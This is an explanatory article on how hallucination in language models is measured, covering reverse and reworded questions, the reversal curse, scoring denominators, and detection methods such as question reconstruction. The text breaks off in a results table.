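# Backward reasoning and adversarial question tests for hallucination in language models

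## What these tests check and how hallucination is counted

A hallucination is a statement that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents as fact but that is false, invented, or unsupported by the material the model was given. Hallucinations usually read as smoothly as true statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give a date only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

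Developers usually measure hallucination by asking a model a long list of factual questions and counting the false answers. The rate can be very low, such as one model's 4% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall. But each question normally asks for its fact in only one form. A user may ask for the same fact in reverse, reword the question, or build a mistake into it. Backward and adversarial tests make these changes deliberately. Backward reasoning means working from an answer or conclusion to the question, conditions or premises that led to it. An adversarial question is one that a tester has chosen or altered because it is likely to make a model answer wrongly. Testers use both to find out how well a low hallucination rate on ordinary questions predicts the rate on altered ones.

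### What counts as a hallucination

An extrinsic hallucination has no support in world knowledge or the model's training data, while an intrinsic hallucination has no support in a document supplied with the question. A true statement can therefore be an intrinsic hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, it has hallucinated.

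Researchers agree less about the extrinsic kind. Bang and colleagues count only conflicts with the training data, and treat plain factual error as a separate problem. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 were asked late in 2024 for the latest host of the Summer Olympics and named Tokyo, it would be out of date by their definition but would not have hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues would count that answer as a hallucination because they include contradictions of external reality. A decent argument for the narrower definition is that the remedies differ. A model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer, but an outdated model needs new information. However, outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so most testers are left with the broader definition. Scores depend on which definition is used, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination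 Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that comparing results across benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) is partly comparing definitions.

Testers look for extrinsic hallucinations mainly through closed-book answering, in which the model relies on its training alone, without search or supplied documents. For intrinsic ones, they use document-based answering, comparing the response with a text they supply. A closed-book test has to keep tools switched off, because otherwise the score no longer measures what the model has stored. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, reports near-perfect performance once models have tools. Each question also needs a single answer that stays true. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) fixes the date for facts that can change, for example by using a question about the US president in 1995 instead of the current one.

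A model abstains when it declines to answer or states that it does not know. Most tests give no credit for this. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why hallucinations persist. If a right answer earns one point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing, guessing is never worse than abstaining. A guessed birthday, for example, has about one chance in 365 of earning the point. On this account, developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, therefore tell the model beforehand that it should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

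Testers then have to sort thousands of responses. Exact matching against an answer key can reject a valid answer that is missing from the key, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. Many testers instead use a judge model, a second language model that compares each response with the reference answer, though it also makes some mistakes. The judge model in Jackson and colleagues' test assigns one of four labels. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A response of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a response that expresses uncertainty without giving a figure counts as not attempted.

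### One fact, asked several ways

The rock band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, in August 1991. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to introduce its WikiProfile benchmark. A tester can put the fact in each of the following forms.

| Test | What the model receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | At which club did Oasis play its first concert? | The Boardwalk |
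| Reverse question | Which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club in Manchester in August 1991? | Oasis |
| Question reconstruction | Which question does this answer: "Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club"? | At which club did Oasis play its first concert? |
| Rewording | What venue hosted the live debut of Oasis? | The Boardwalk |
| False premise | Why did Oasis choose the Haçienda for its first concert? | It did not; the concert was at the Boardwalk |

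Calderon and colleagues define the direct and reverse questions by the order in which items appear in the source text. The direct question asks for the item mentioned second, here the club, and the reverse question asks for the item mentioned first, the band. A wrong answer to the direct question suggests that the model either never stored the fact or cannot retrieve it from that question. If the model answers the direct question correctly but gets the reverse one wrong, missing knowledge is a less likely explanation. The model has the fact in some form but fails to retrieve it when the question starts from the club.

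The reverse question includes the city and the date to rule out a second defensible answer. Calderon and colleagues' introductory version asks only which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. That could also be the Clash, which made its debut at a Sheffield venue later known by the same name. A judge model with "Oasis" in its answer key would mark "the Clash" wrong, and the tester would record a failure caused by a carelessly reversed question.

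Question reconstruction means giving a model only an answer, asking which question it answers, and comparing the result with the original question. A mismatch suggests that the answer did not address the user's question or was too general to identify it. For example, "the Boardwalk" alone could answer hundreds of questions. A match is weak evidence that the answer is true, because the false sentence "Oasis played its first concert at the Haçienda club" leads back to the same question as the true sentence, which names the Boardwalk.

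A rewording is a new version of a question that keeps its meaning and its correct answer. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) defines "same meaning" by requiring that each version entail the other. If the model's answer changes between versions, it probably depended on the phrasing. The change may also be due to chance, since models often give different answers to an identical question, so a careful tester also asks the unchanged question again as a re-ask control.

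A false premise is an untrue assumption in a question. The Haçienda was a different Manchester club, so a model that goes on to explain the band's choice has accepted the false premise, even though it may give the correct fact when asked directly. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) goes further, with questions about terms and events that do not exist.

Two other kinds of test suit this fact less well. A question with a tempting wrong answer needs one that is easier to recall than the correct answer. King Tut's Wah Wah Hut in Glasgow, where the co-owner of Creation Records discovered Oasis in 1993, might serve as that wrong answer. An inverted problem gives the model the result of a worked problem and asks for one of the original conditions, but a fact about a concert has no conditions to recover.

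A model can fail these tests without hallucinating. Suppose a model places the first Oasis concert at the Boardwalk and then, asked the reverse question, responds that it does not know. It has failed to retrieve a fact but has asserted nothing false. If it had answered "the Stone Roses", it would have hallucinated. A test that records only right and wrong answers counts both responses as wrong, so a drop in the score on altered questions could come from either.

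### Three denominators

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated responses divided by a total, and publications use different totals. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 40. It answered wrongly on 10% of all questions, 16.7% of the 60 it attempted, and 20% of the 50 it did not answer correctly.

Published hallucination rates divide errors by different totals. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives errors as a share of all questions. Bang and colleagues divide errors by the number of questions the model attempted. Jackson and colleagues divide them by the number of questions the model did not answer fully correctly. Their formula is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct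 ones and *a* the number of abstentions. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a fully correct one.

A model can lower any of the three by abstaining more, depending on which questions it abstains on. The table shows the model above with only its abstentions changed.

| Behaviour | Correct / wrong / abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
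|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 / 10 / 40 | 10% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Also abstains on 5 questions it had answered wrongly | 50 / 5 / 45 | 5% | 9.1% | 10% |
| Also abstains on half of its attempts, right and wrong alike | 25 / 5 / 70 | 5% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Also abstains on 10 questions it had answered correctly | 40 / 10 / 50 | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Abstains on everything | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

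A model should abstain on questions it would get wrong, and doing so lowers all three figures. Abstaining indiscriminately leaves errors as a share of attempts unchanged, but cuts errors as a share of questions not answered correctly to a third of the old value. A model that withholds ten right answers makes as many errors as before and is less useful, yet its rate by Jackson and colleagues' formula improves.

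The choice of denominator makes a large difference in real results. OpenAI compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, the predecessor of SimpleQA Verified. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The error rate is 26% for the newer model and 75% for the older as a share of all questions, 54% and 76% as a share of attempted questions, and 33% and 99% as a share of questions not answered correctly. The newer model's rate is lower on all three measures, but the gap ranges from 22 to 66 percentage points.

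Changing the denominator can also nearly eliminate a gap between models. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku has a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 81%. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 39%. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives wrong answers on about 22% of all questions for Haiku and 49% for GPT-5. Among only the responses marked right or wrong, which excludes partial answers, Haiku was wrong about 58% of the time and GPT-5 about 56%, though Haiku gave far fewer such responses.

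Reporting accuracy and abstention next to the hallucination rate removes most of the ambiguity. Bang and colleagues report all three. Of the 13 models they tested, Llama-3.1-405B hallucinated least often when it attempted an answer (27%), but it declined to answer 57% of questions that they had built to be answerable from Wikipedia. Combining these measures into one score is harder. Jackson and colleagues' main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by all questions, so a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

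Jung and Gonen score questions about invented things differently. There is nothing true to report about a disease that does not exist, so they count every response other than an abstention as a hallucination and divide by the total number of queries. If they divided by attempts instead, any model that answered even once would have a rate of 100%.

### Checking an answer and evaluating a model

People use these methods for two purposes. One is to check a single answer when they do not know whether it is true. They ask the model again, in reverse or in other words, and treat disagreement as a warning. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) is an early example that works on whole passages. For Kalai's birthday, even repeating the same question would have revealed an error without anyone knowing the true date, since three different dates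 cannot all be right.

Such a check can pass a false answer, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it under every wording. It can also cast doubt on a true answer, because a model may give the Boardwalk correctly and then fail the reverse question.

The other job is to evaluate a model. The tester has an answer key and many questions, and wants a rate. A single odd answer matters less than the comparison between ordinary and altered questions about the same facts, with the same instruction about abstaining and the same denominator for both. Even then, whether the hallucination rate rises or falls can depend on which denominator the tester chose. Suppose the model from the 100-question example receives the reverse version of each question, and now answers 30 correctly, answers 10 wrongly and abstains on 60. Its hallucination rate stays at 10% of all questions,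 rises from 16.7% to 25% of attempts, and falls from 20% to 14.3% of the questions not answered correctly. It also gives 20 fewer correct answers than before.

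## Asking for a known fact in the reverse direction

Mechanically reversing a question often produces one with too many answers. For example, "Where was Liam Gallagher, the singer of Oasis, born?" has one answer, Manchester, but "Who was born in Manchester?" has many.

### Checking that each question has one answer

Books and authors have the same problem, as do radio stations and their owners, because one author may have written many books and one owner may have many stations. The tester can drop such facts or add a detail that singles out the intended item. Calderon and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions for WikiProfile. They give the example of the film *There's Still Tomorrow*, which premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Other films premiered there too, so the reverse question also names the director, Paola Cortellesi.

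An added detail can make the reverse question too easy. Cumulus Media owns many radio stations, including WWWQ. Adding the station's frequency, 99.7 FM, would narrow the question down, but a model could then answer from the frequency without knowing who owns the station. The instructions to Gemini exclude this fact altogether. A simple check for such cases is to delete the original answer from the reverse question and see whether the rest still identifies the target. The Rome example arguably fails this check. *There's Still Tomorrow* was Cortellesi's first film as a director, so a model might identify it from the director's name without knowing about the festival.

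Both questions must also concern the same fact. Asking for the third film in the Ice Age series does not reverse asking when *Ice Age: Dawn of the Dinosaurs* came out, because it leaves out the release date. Calderon and colleagues discard questions with a guessable answer, such as what Canada's annual celebration of its national flag is called (National Flag of Canada Day). They also discard questions whose answer changes over time, unless the wording fixes a date.

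A question written from one Wikipedia passage may have a second valid answer that the passage doesn't mention, such as the other Boardwalk club in Sheffield. Calderon and colleagues therefore have Gemini answer each question using Google Search. They then use a separate prompt to check that answer, and reject the question if the answer includes a request for clarification, offers several possibilities or depends on how the question is read.

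Roughly 4,400 facts had a direct question that passed the search check. About 2,500 were left after Gemini wrote the reverse questions, checked each pair and ran the search check again, a loss of some 44%. Anyone who wants to reverse an existing list of questions should start with a much longer list than they need in the end.

Some poor questions still pass screening. The researchers reviewed by hand 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and removed 43. They then checked 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, and found three errors. One of the reverse questions asks whose activities the FBI tried to subvert by placing an operative in the local Black Panthers organisation. The answer key gives Fred Hampton, one of the party's leaders. GPT-5-mini answered with the party, which is hardly a hallucination. The study's usual judge model labelled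 this answer partially correct, but a second judge model labelled it incorrect.

### The reversal curse

Early experiments on reversed questions used models that are now several generations old. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, that is, trained the finished model further on a small set of new texts. The texts described invented celebrities, so the model could not have read about them before. The name came first in one group of 30 facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first in another group. The model saw each fact in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

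When a question followed the training order, the largest version of GPT-3 produced the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of names. The second figure is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When the question reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.1% and 0.0%. When a reversed question gave a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Accuracy on reversed questions did not improve with larger models, more data, or added texts that presented other celebrities in both orders.

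A model such as GPT-4 can work out "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the prompt, so the failure is not one of logic. The model fails when it has to retrieve the fact from its training.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave it the parent's name from each pair and asked for the child, and it answered correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked for her son.

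The 79% and the 33% are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of all the parent questions and the second is a share of only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. A parent may also have several children, so some of the reverse questions would fail a check that each question has only one correct answer. And GPT-4 may sometimes have declined to answer, because OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. Berglund and colleagues raise this last possibility, but they found that Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The gap is therefore probably real, but the other 67% is not a hallucination rate.

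### Why the order of training matters

Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right and are trained to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on the sentence "A is B" raises the probability of B given A, *p*(B | A). The reverse question depends on *p*(A | B), which the sentence does not directly train. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had earlier reported results consistent with this explanation. On one reversal task, GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy, while Llama scored 0%.

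A rival explanation is that models never learn that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations separately in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small models from scratch on invented families, with sentences of the form "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to invert the relation but keeps the names in their training order. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the relation as the model learned it but reverses the names. In the best settings, the models reached over 95% accuracy on inverted relations, while accuracy on reversed names peaked at around 50%. For facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders, the gap almost disappeared.

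This is good evidence that order is the cause, at least in small models that learn from template sentences. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the gap between the two orders in a model trained on ordinary text.

Training in the missing direction improves reverse recall, as expected if order is the problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used masking, which hides part of a sentence and trains the model to restore it, so the model sometimes has to predict the first-named item from the second. On the invented celebrities from 2023, ordinary training left reverse accuracy near zero. Masking raised it to 86.4% for BERT-Large, an older model that uses the text on both sides of a gap, and to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, an autoregressive model. When the researchers never hid the first-named item, accuracy fell to 0%.

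Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign that a model that can recall a fact in both directions stores it as a single, reversible record. Inside the models, the representation of a fact stayed far from that of its reverse, and a simple classifier often could not distinguish the step between them from the step between two separate facts. They take this to mean that the model stores a separate entry for each direction. Their classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a nonlinear link remains possible.

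Jeon and colleagues' mathematical analysis of masked diffusion models fits this explanation. These models generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order, and they suffer less from the reversal curse. In a one-layer model, a token B at position *j* adds *α*ᵢⱼ*Y*(A,B) to the score of candidate A at the hidden position *i*. *Y*(A,B) is the stored strength of the link from B to A, and *α*ᵢⱼ is the attention that position *i* pays to position *j*. Training on "[blank] is B" strengthens *Y*(A,B). The reverse query "B is [blank]" uses the same stored value, because only the attention weight depends on position. Training an autoregressive model on "A is B" strengthens only the link from A to B, which is stored as a separate value. The proof covers only one layer, but experiments on two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, gave results consistent with it.

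Developers can also change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. This made the models far better at reversal tasks but doubled the number of tokens to process.

A newer method doesn't require reversed text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on statements about 100 invented couples. When trained only on statements of the form "Alice's husband is Bob", the model answered almost none of the reverse questions correctly. When the researchers added statements that carry no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", accuracy rose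 to about 50%.

The training recipe is fragile. The plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but fell to 10% for names of three tokens. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, copying the name in the question, so it answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. Getting half of the reversed facts right in a small experiment is real progress from zero, but a tester cannot assume that a given commercial model has had this kind of training, or that it would be enough.

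### Missing knowledge and failed recall

In these experiments, the researchers chose the text used to train the model. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a commercial model's training data contained a fact, let alone the order in which its parts appeared. A wrong answer may therefore come from missing knowledge or from failure to recall a stored fact. More training data or a larger model might fix missing knowledge, but recall failures call for better use of what the model has already stored.

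WikiProfile is meant to distinguish the two using only a model's answers. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

| What the questions measure | Number | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the fact is encoded | 2 | The article's text up to the word before "Bobby Paterson", to complete; the same text with a direct question at the end |
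| Whether the model knows it | 4 | A direct question about the bassist and a reverse question about the band, each in two wordings |
| Whether it recognises the answer | 4 | The same four questions, each with four options |

Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million responses, eight to every question from each of 13 models, with and without thinking (generating intermediate reasoning before the final answer). A question's grade is the number of correct responses divided by the number of correct and incorrect responses combined. A fact counts as encoded if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, without thinking. It counts as known only if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. Profiling one leading model this way costs about $500, and a tester can save money by leaving out the multiple-choice questions or taking fewer samples.

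The table below shows results for six of the models, all released in 2025. The last column counts facts that a model had encoded but could not recall even with thinking.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking | Encoded but never known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 17.6% |
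| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 13.0% |

The smallest model mostly lacks the facts. The strongest models encode 95–98% of them, but without thinking they still fail to recall 26% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 34% (GPT-5) of all facts, even though they have encoded them. The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%, but its detailed results support the higher figures.

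Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as "encoded" if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as "known" only if it passes all four. A model that passed each question with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would encode 99.75% of facts and know only 81%, even though all the questions were equally hard for it. In practice, models tend to pass or fail questions about the same fact together, so the real distortion is smaller. The encoding questions also come with a passage of about 100 words, which may help a model guess. It seems safe to say that strong models fail to recall many facts they hold, but the exact number is less certain.

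The comparison between directions is cleaner, because a model must answer two wordings of the question correctly in each direction. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 did this for 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Of the 13 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse.

The nine-point gap understates how often direction matters, because GPT-5 failed on some facts only in the direct form. The published figures imply that it passed in both directions for about 65% of its encoded facts, only in the direct form for 18% and only in reverse for 9%. It therefore failed in reverse on roughly 22% of the facts it passed in the direct form. Some of these differences between directions are probably due to chance, because facts close to the 0.5 threshold can land on either side of it.

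The popularity of the facts also affects the results. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. But of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones. A test that compares direct questions about famous people with reverse questions about obscure ones would therefore mostly measure the effect of fame rather than the effect of reversing the question.

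### Recognising the answer and thinking towards it

Models' disadvantage on reverse questions disappears when the questions are multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse.

That may be too strong. The options include the band's name, so a model can recall the bassist of each band listed and pick the one that matches. A model that had stored only the forward entry could therefore pass. The result does show that the fact is not missing, and that multiple choice is a poor test for reversal failures because it supplies the name the model has trouble producing.

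In models trained to use thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall without it. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two. It is a little surprising that thinking helps, because recalling a fact requires no calculation, unlike solving a reversed mathematical problem.

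Calderon and colleagues favour the explanation that thinking generates related details, which make the stored fact easier to reach. They point out that thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts a model had not encoded. But their evidence does not distinguish this explanation from another, that the model lists likely bands and checks each one in the forward direction, because that would also work only for encoded facts.

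The benefit of thinking seems to depend on training. Google's Gemma 3 models, which had no special training for thinking, did not close the gap when researchers told them to reason step by step. GPT-5 has a clear reversal problem with thinking off and a barely visible one with it on, so a reversal result means little unless the tester reports which setting was used.

### When a failed reverse question is a hallucination

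A failed reverse question is a hallucination only if the model names a wrong entity instead of abstaining. WikiProfile's failures do involve wrong answers, because the grade excludes "I don't know" responses, which the judge model labels "other". A model that answers correctly once and abstains seven times gets a perfect grade on that question, but if its one answer is wrong, it gets zero. A question can count as failed only if the model gave at least one wrong answer, and at least as many wrong answers as right ones. If the model abstained all eight times, the question has no grade.

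However, the prompt for the open questions without thinking was "Respond only with the answer to the question", which discourages a model from expressing doubt. Fewer than 5% of responses fell outside the correct and incorrect labels. GPT-5's failures on 26% of encoded facts in reverse therefore show how it behaves when a user presses it for an answer. It could name wrong entities at a different rate if the prompt stated, as the one in AA-Omniscience does, that abstaining is better than being wrong.

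To measure how often a model hallucinates on reversed questions, a tester can take facts that the model has answered correctly in the direct form, ask for them in reverse with explicit permission to abstain, and record right, wrong and abstaining responses separately. Suppose the model gets 78 of 100 such facts right in reverse. If it abstains on 20 of the other 22 and names a wrong entity for 2, its hallucination rate is 2% of all questions. With the same accuracy, the rate would be 20% if it abstained on 2 and named a wrong entity for 20.

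## Reconstructing the question from the answer

Reverse questions suit a tester who has an answer key. Someone who has just received an answer from a chatbot usually has no key, but can still check the answer by having the model reconstruct the question from it. If the model does not recover the original question, the answer is suspect.

Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) developed *InterrogateLLM*, a version of this check that later researchers often use for comparison. They liken it to police interviews, in which an investigator asks for the same story several times because liars tend to contradict themselves. They admit that the technique can fail, since some liars stay consistent and some honest witnesses misremember.

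### How the check works

The tester writes a few example questions with their answers, adds the user's question, and has the model answer it. If the user's question is about a film's cast, the examples would ask about the casts of other films. The tester then reverses each example so that the answer comes before the question, and adds the model's answer at the end. The model continues the pattern by writing a question for that answer, without seeing the original question.

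A single reconstruction could go wrong by chance, so the tester collects several. Yehuda and colleagues used five (*K* = 5). They raised the temperature, which controls how much the model's word choice varies, with each reconstruction. Reconstruction *i*, counting from 0, has the temperature *T*ᵢ = *T*₀ + (1 − *T*₀)*i*/*K*. With the default *T*₀ of 0.6, the five temperatures are 0.60, 0.68, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.92. Raising the temperature makes the model less likely to write the same question five times.

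An embedding model then converts each question into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), is 1 if they point the same way and falls as they diverge. If *q* is the vector of the original question and *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the vectors of the *K* reconstructions, the score is their average similarity:

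*S* = [cos(*q*, *r*₁) + … + cos(*q*, *r*ₖ)] / *K*

The tester flags the answer as a likely hallucination if *S* is below a threshold, which Yehuda and colleagues set at 0.91. (One sentence in their paper reverses this rule, but their algorithm and reasoning are both consistent with flagging low scores.) To find the threshold, they took pairs of questions from Quora, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings, and chose the value that best separated the two groups.

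Suppose a user asks "What actors played in the 1995 movie Jumanji?" and the model names Robin Williams, Sally Field and Pierce Brosnan, who starred together in *Mrs. Doubtfire*. The model might reconstruct the following questions. The similarities are illustrative.

| Film named in the reconstructed question | Similarity to the original question |
|---|---|
| Mrs. Doubtfire | 0.87 |
| Mrs. Doubtfire | 0.87 |
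| Jumanji | 1.00 |
| Hook | 0.84 |
| Mrs. Doubtfire | 0.87 |

The average is 4.45 / 5 = 0.89, so the tester flags the answer. If one of the three questions about *Mrs. Doubtfire* had been about *Jumanji*, the average would have been 0.916 and the false answer would have passed. It would also have passed if the tester had used the highest similarity instead of the average. Yehuda and colleagues found that the average worked better in most cases.

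Questions about two different films can share every word except the title and the year, so their similarity may be high even when the model has recovered the wrong film. A threshold that separates Quora questions may therefore work poorly on a set of near-identical questions. It is safer to set the threshold using questions of the same kind with known answers, or to use a judge model to check whether two questions mean the same thing.

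### Results on films, books and capitals

Yehuda and colleagues tested GPT-3 and two sizes of Meta's Llama-2, all now several generations old. The models had to name the casts of 3,000 films, the authors and publication years of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. They compared their method with SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, which asks the model the original question several more times and has a model judge whether each new answer supports the first.

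In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of all answers that are hallucinations. The other columns give balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinations a method flags and the share of correct answers it lets through. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model and task | Hallucination rate | Same model reconstructs | All three models reconstruct | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
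| GPT-3, films | 37% | 73.9% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-3, books | 38% | 67.3% | 65.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama-2 7B, films | 87% | 75.0% | 81.3% | 63.4% |
| Llama-2 7B, books | 66% | 70.7% | 76.1% | 71.0% |
| Llama-2 7B, capitals | 25% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2 13B, films | 72% | 74.6% | 77.3% | 68.9% |
| Llama-2 13B, books | 58% | 70.9% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Llama-2 13B, capitals | 60% | 99.1% | 96.4% | 89.1% |

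GPT-3 has no row for capitals because it got all of them right, leaving no hallucinations to detect. Reconstruction by GPT-3 itself did not flag 99.4% of those correct answers, compared with 97.7% for SelfCheckGPT.

The rates for films probably overstate how much the models made up. An answer counted as a hallucination if its overlap with the real cast was below 80%. Overlap was the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. The paper's example answer for *Jumanji* has 26 names. A model that gave only ten of them would score 38% and count as hallucinating, even though every name was correct.

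When a model checked its own answers, reconstruction beat SelfCheckGPT in seven of the eight rows, but some of that advantage comes from the threshold. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a method gives a random hallucination a worse score than a random correct answer, with 0.5 being chance. For Llama-2 7B on films, the AUC was 0.823 for reconstruction and 0.820 for SelfCheckGPT, so the 12-point gap in balanced accuracy comes mostly from where each method set its threshold.

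An even simpler method, which compares the question's vector directly with the answer's, had an AUC of 0.770 on the same task, and reconstruction added little to that. Reconstruction helped much more with GPT-3's answers about books, where the direct comparison had an AUC of 0.530, close to chance, and reconstruction by GPT-3 reached 0.709.

Using several models to reconstruct the question helped with Llama-2's answers about films and books. Yehuda and colleagues noticed that a model could sometimes reconstruct the original question from an answer it had made up, as if the false link existed in both directions. A second model is less likely to have the same false link. But balanced accuracy on GPT-3's answers fell when the two weaker Llama models were added, so the second model should be good at the task.

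### Asking again as the alternative

SelfCheckGPT remains a common baseline. The version in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) generates one answer at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1. If at least half of the later answers agree with the first, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. A judge model compares the answers, with instructions to ignore whether they are correct and check only whether they name the same thing.

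SelfCheckGPT misses errors that the model makes every time. Yehuda and colleagues often found the same mistake in its extra answers, so it classified the hallucination as factual. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also warns that checks of this kind fail if the model is overconfident. Reconstruction has some advantage here because it does not repeat the question that led to the mistake.

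*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) shows how poorly repeated asking can detect hallucinations. Its Scientist QA test contains questions about pairs of scientists, which models often get wrong even though they have learned the separate facts. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT had an AUC of 0.58. A checking program with access to the scientists' full profiles reached 0.987, so it makes sense to look an answer up first when that is possible.

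### Hiding the subject of a passage

Reverse Validation, the method proposed in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, checks a whole passage, which may contain a dozen claims, by having the model recover the passage's subject rather than a question. Suppose a model has written a short article about the band Lacrimosa. The tester hides the name and has the model turn the remaining claims into a question or a numbered list of requirements. The tester then asks the model, in a new prompt, which entity fits, and the article passes if the model answers "Lacrimosa".

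In the version with a list, the model must also state what percentage of the requirements the entity meets, and the article passes only if the figure is above 90%. Without this condition, a model that found no perfect match might offer the nearest one, letting a false article pass.

The researchers tested the method on PHD, a benchmark of 300 short articles that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 about subjects from Wikipedia. They chose 100 subjects from each of three bands of Google result counts, using the counts as a rough guide to how much of ChatGPT's training data covered each subject. Three annotators checked the articles' claims against Wikipedia and, where necessary, the wider web. They failed any article with at least one false or unverifiable claim, which was 78 of the 300.

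The counts below follow from the published precision and recall of the version with a list.

| Google results for the subject | Articles with an error | Of these, flagged | Sound articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 40 | 34 | 33 of 60 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 24 | 17 | 12 of 76 |
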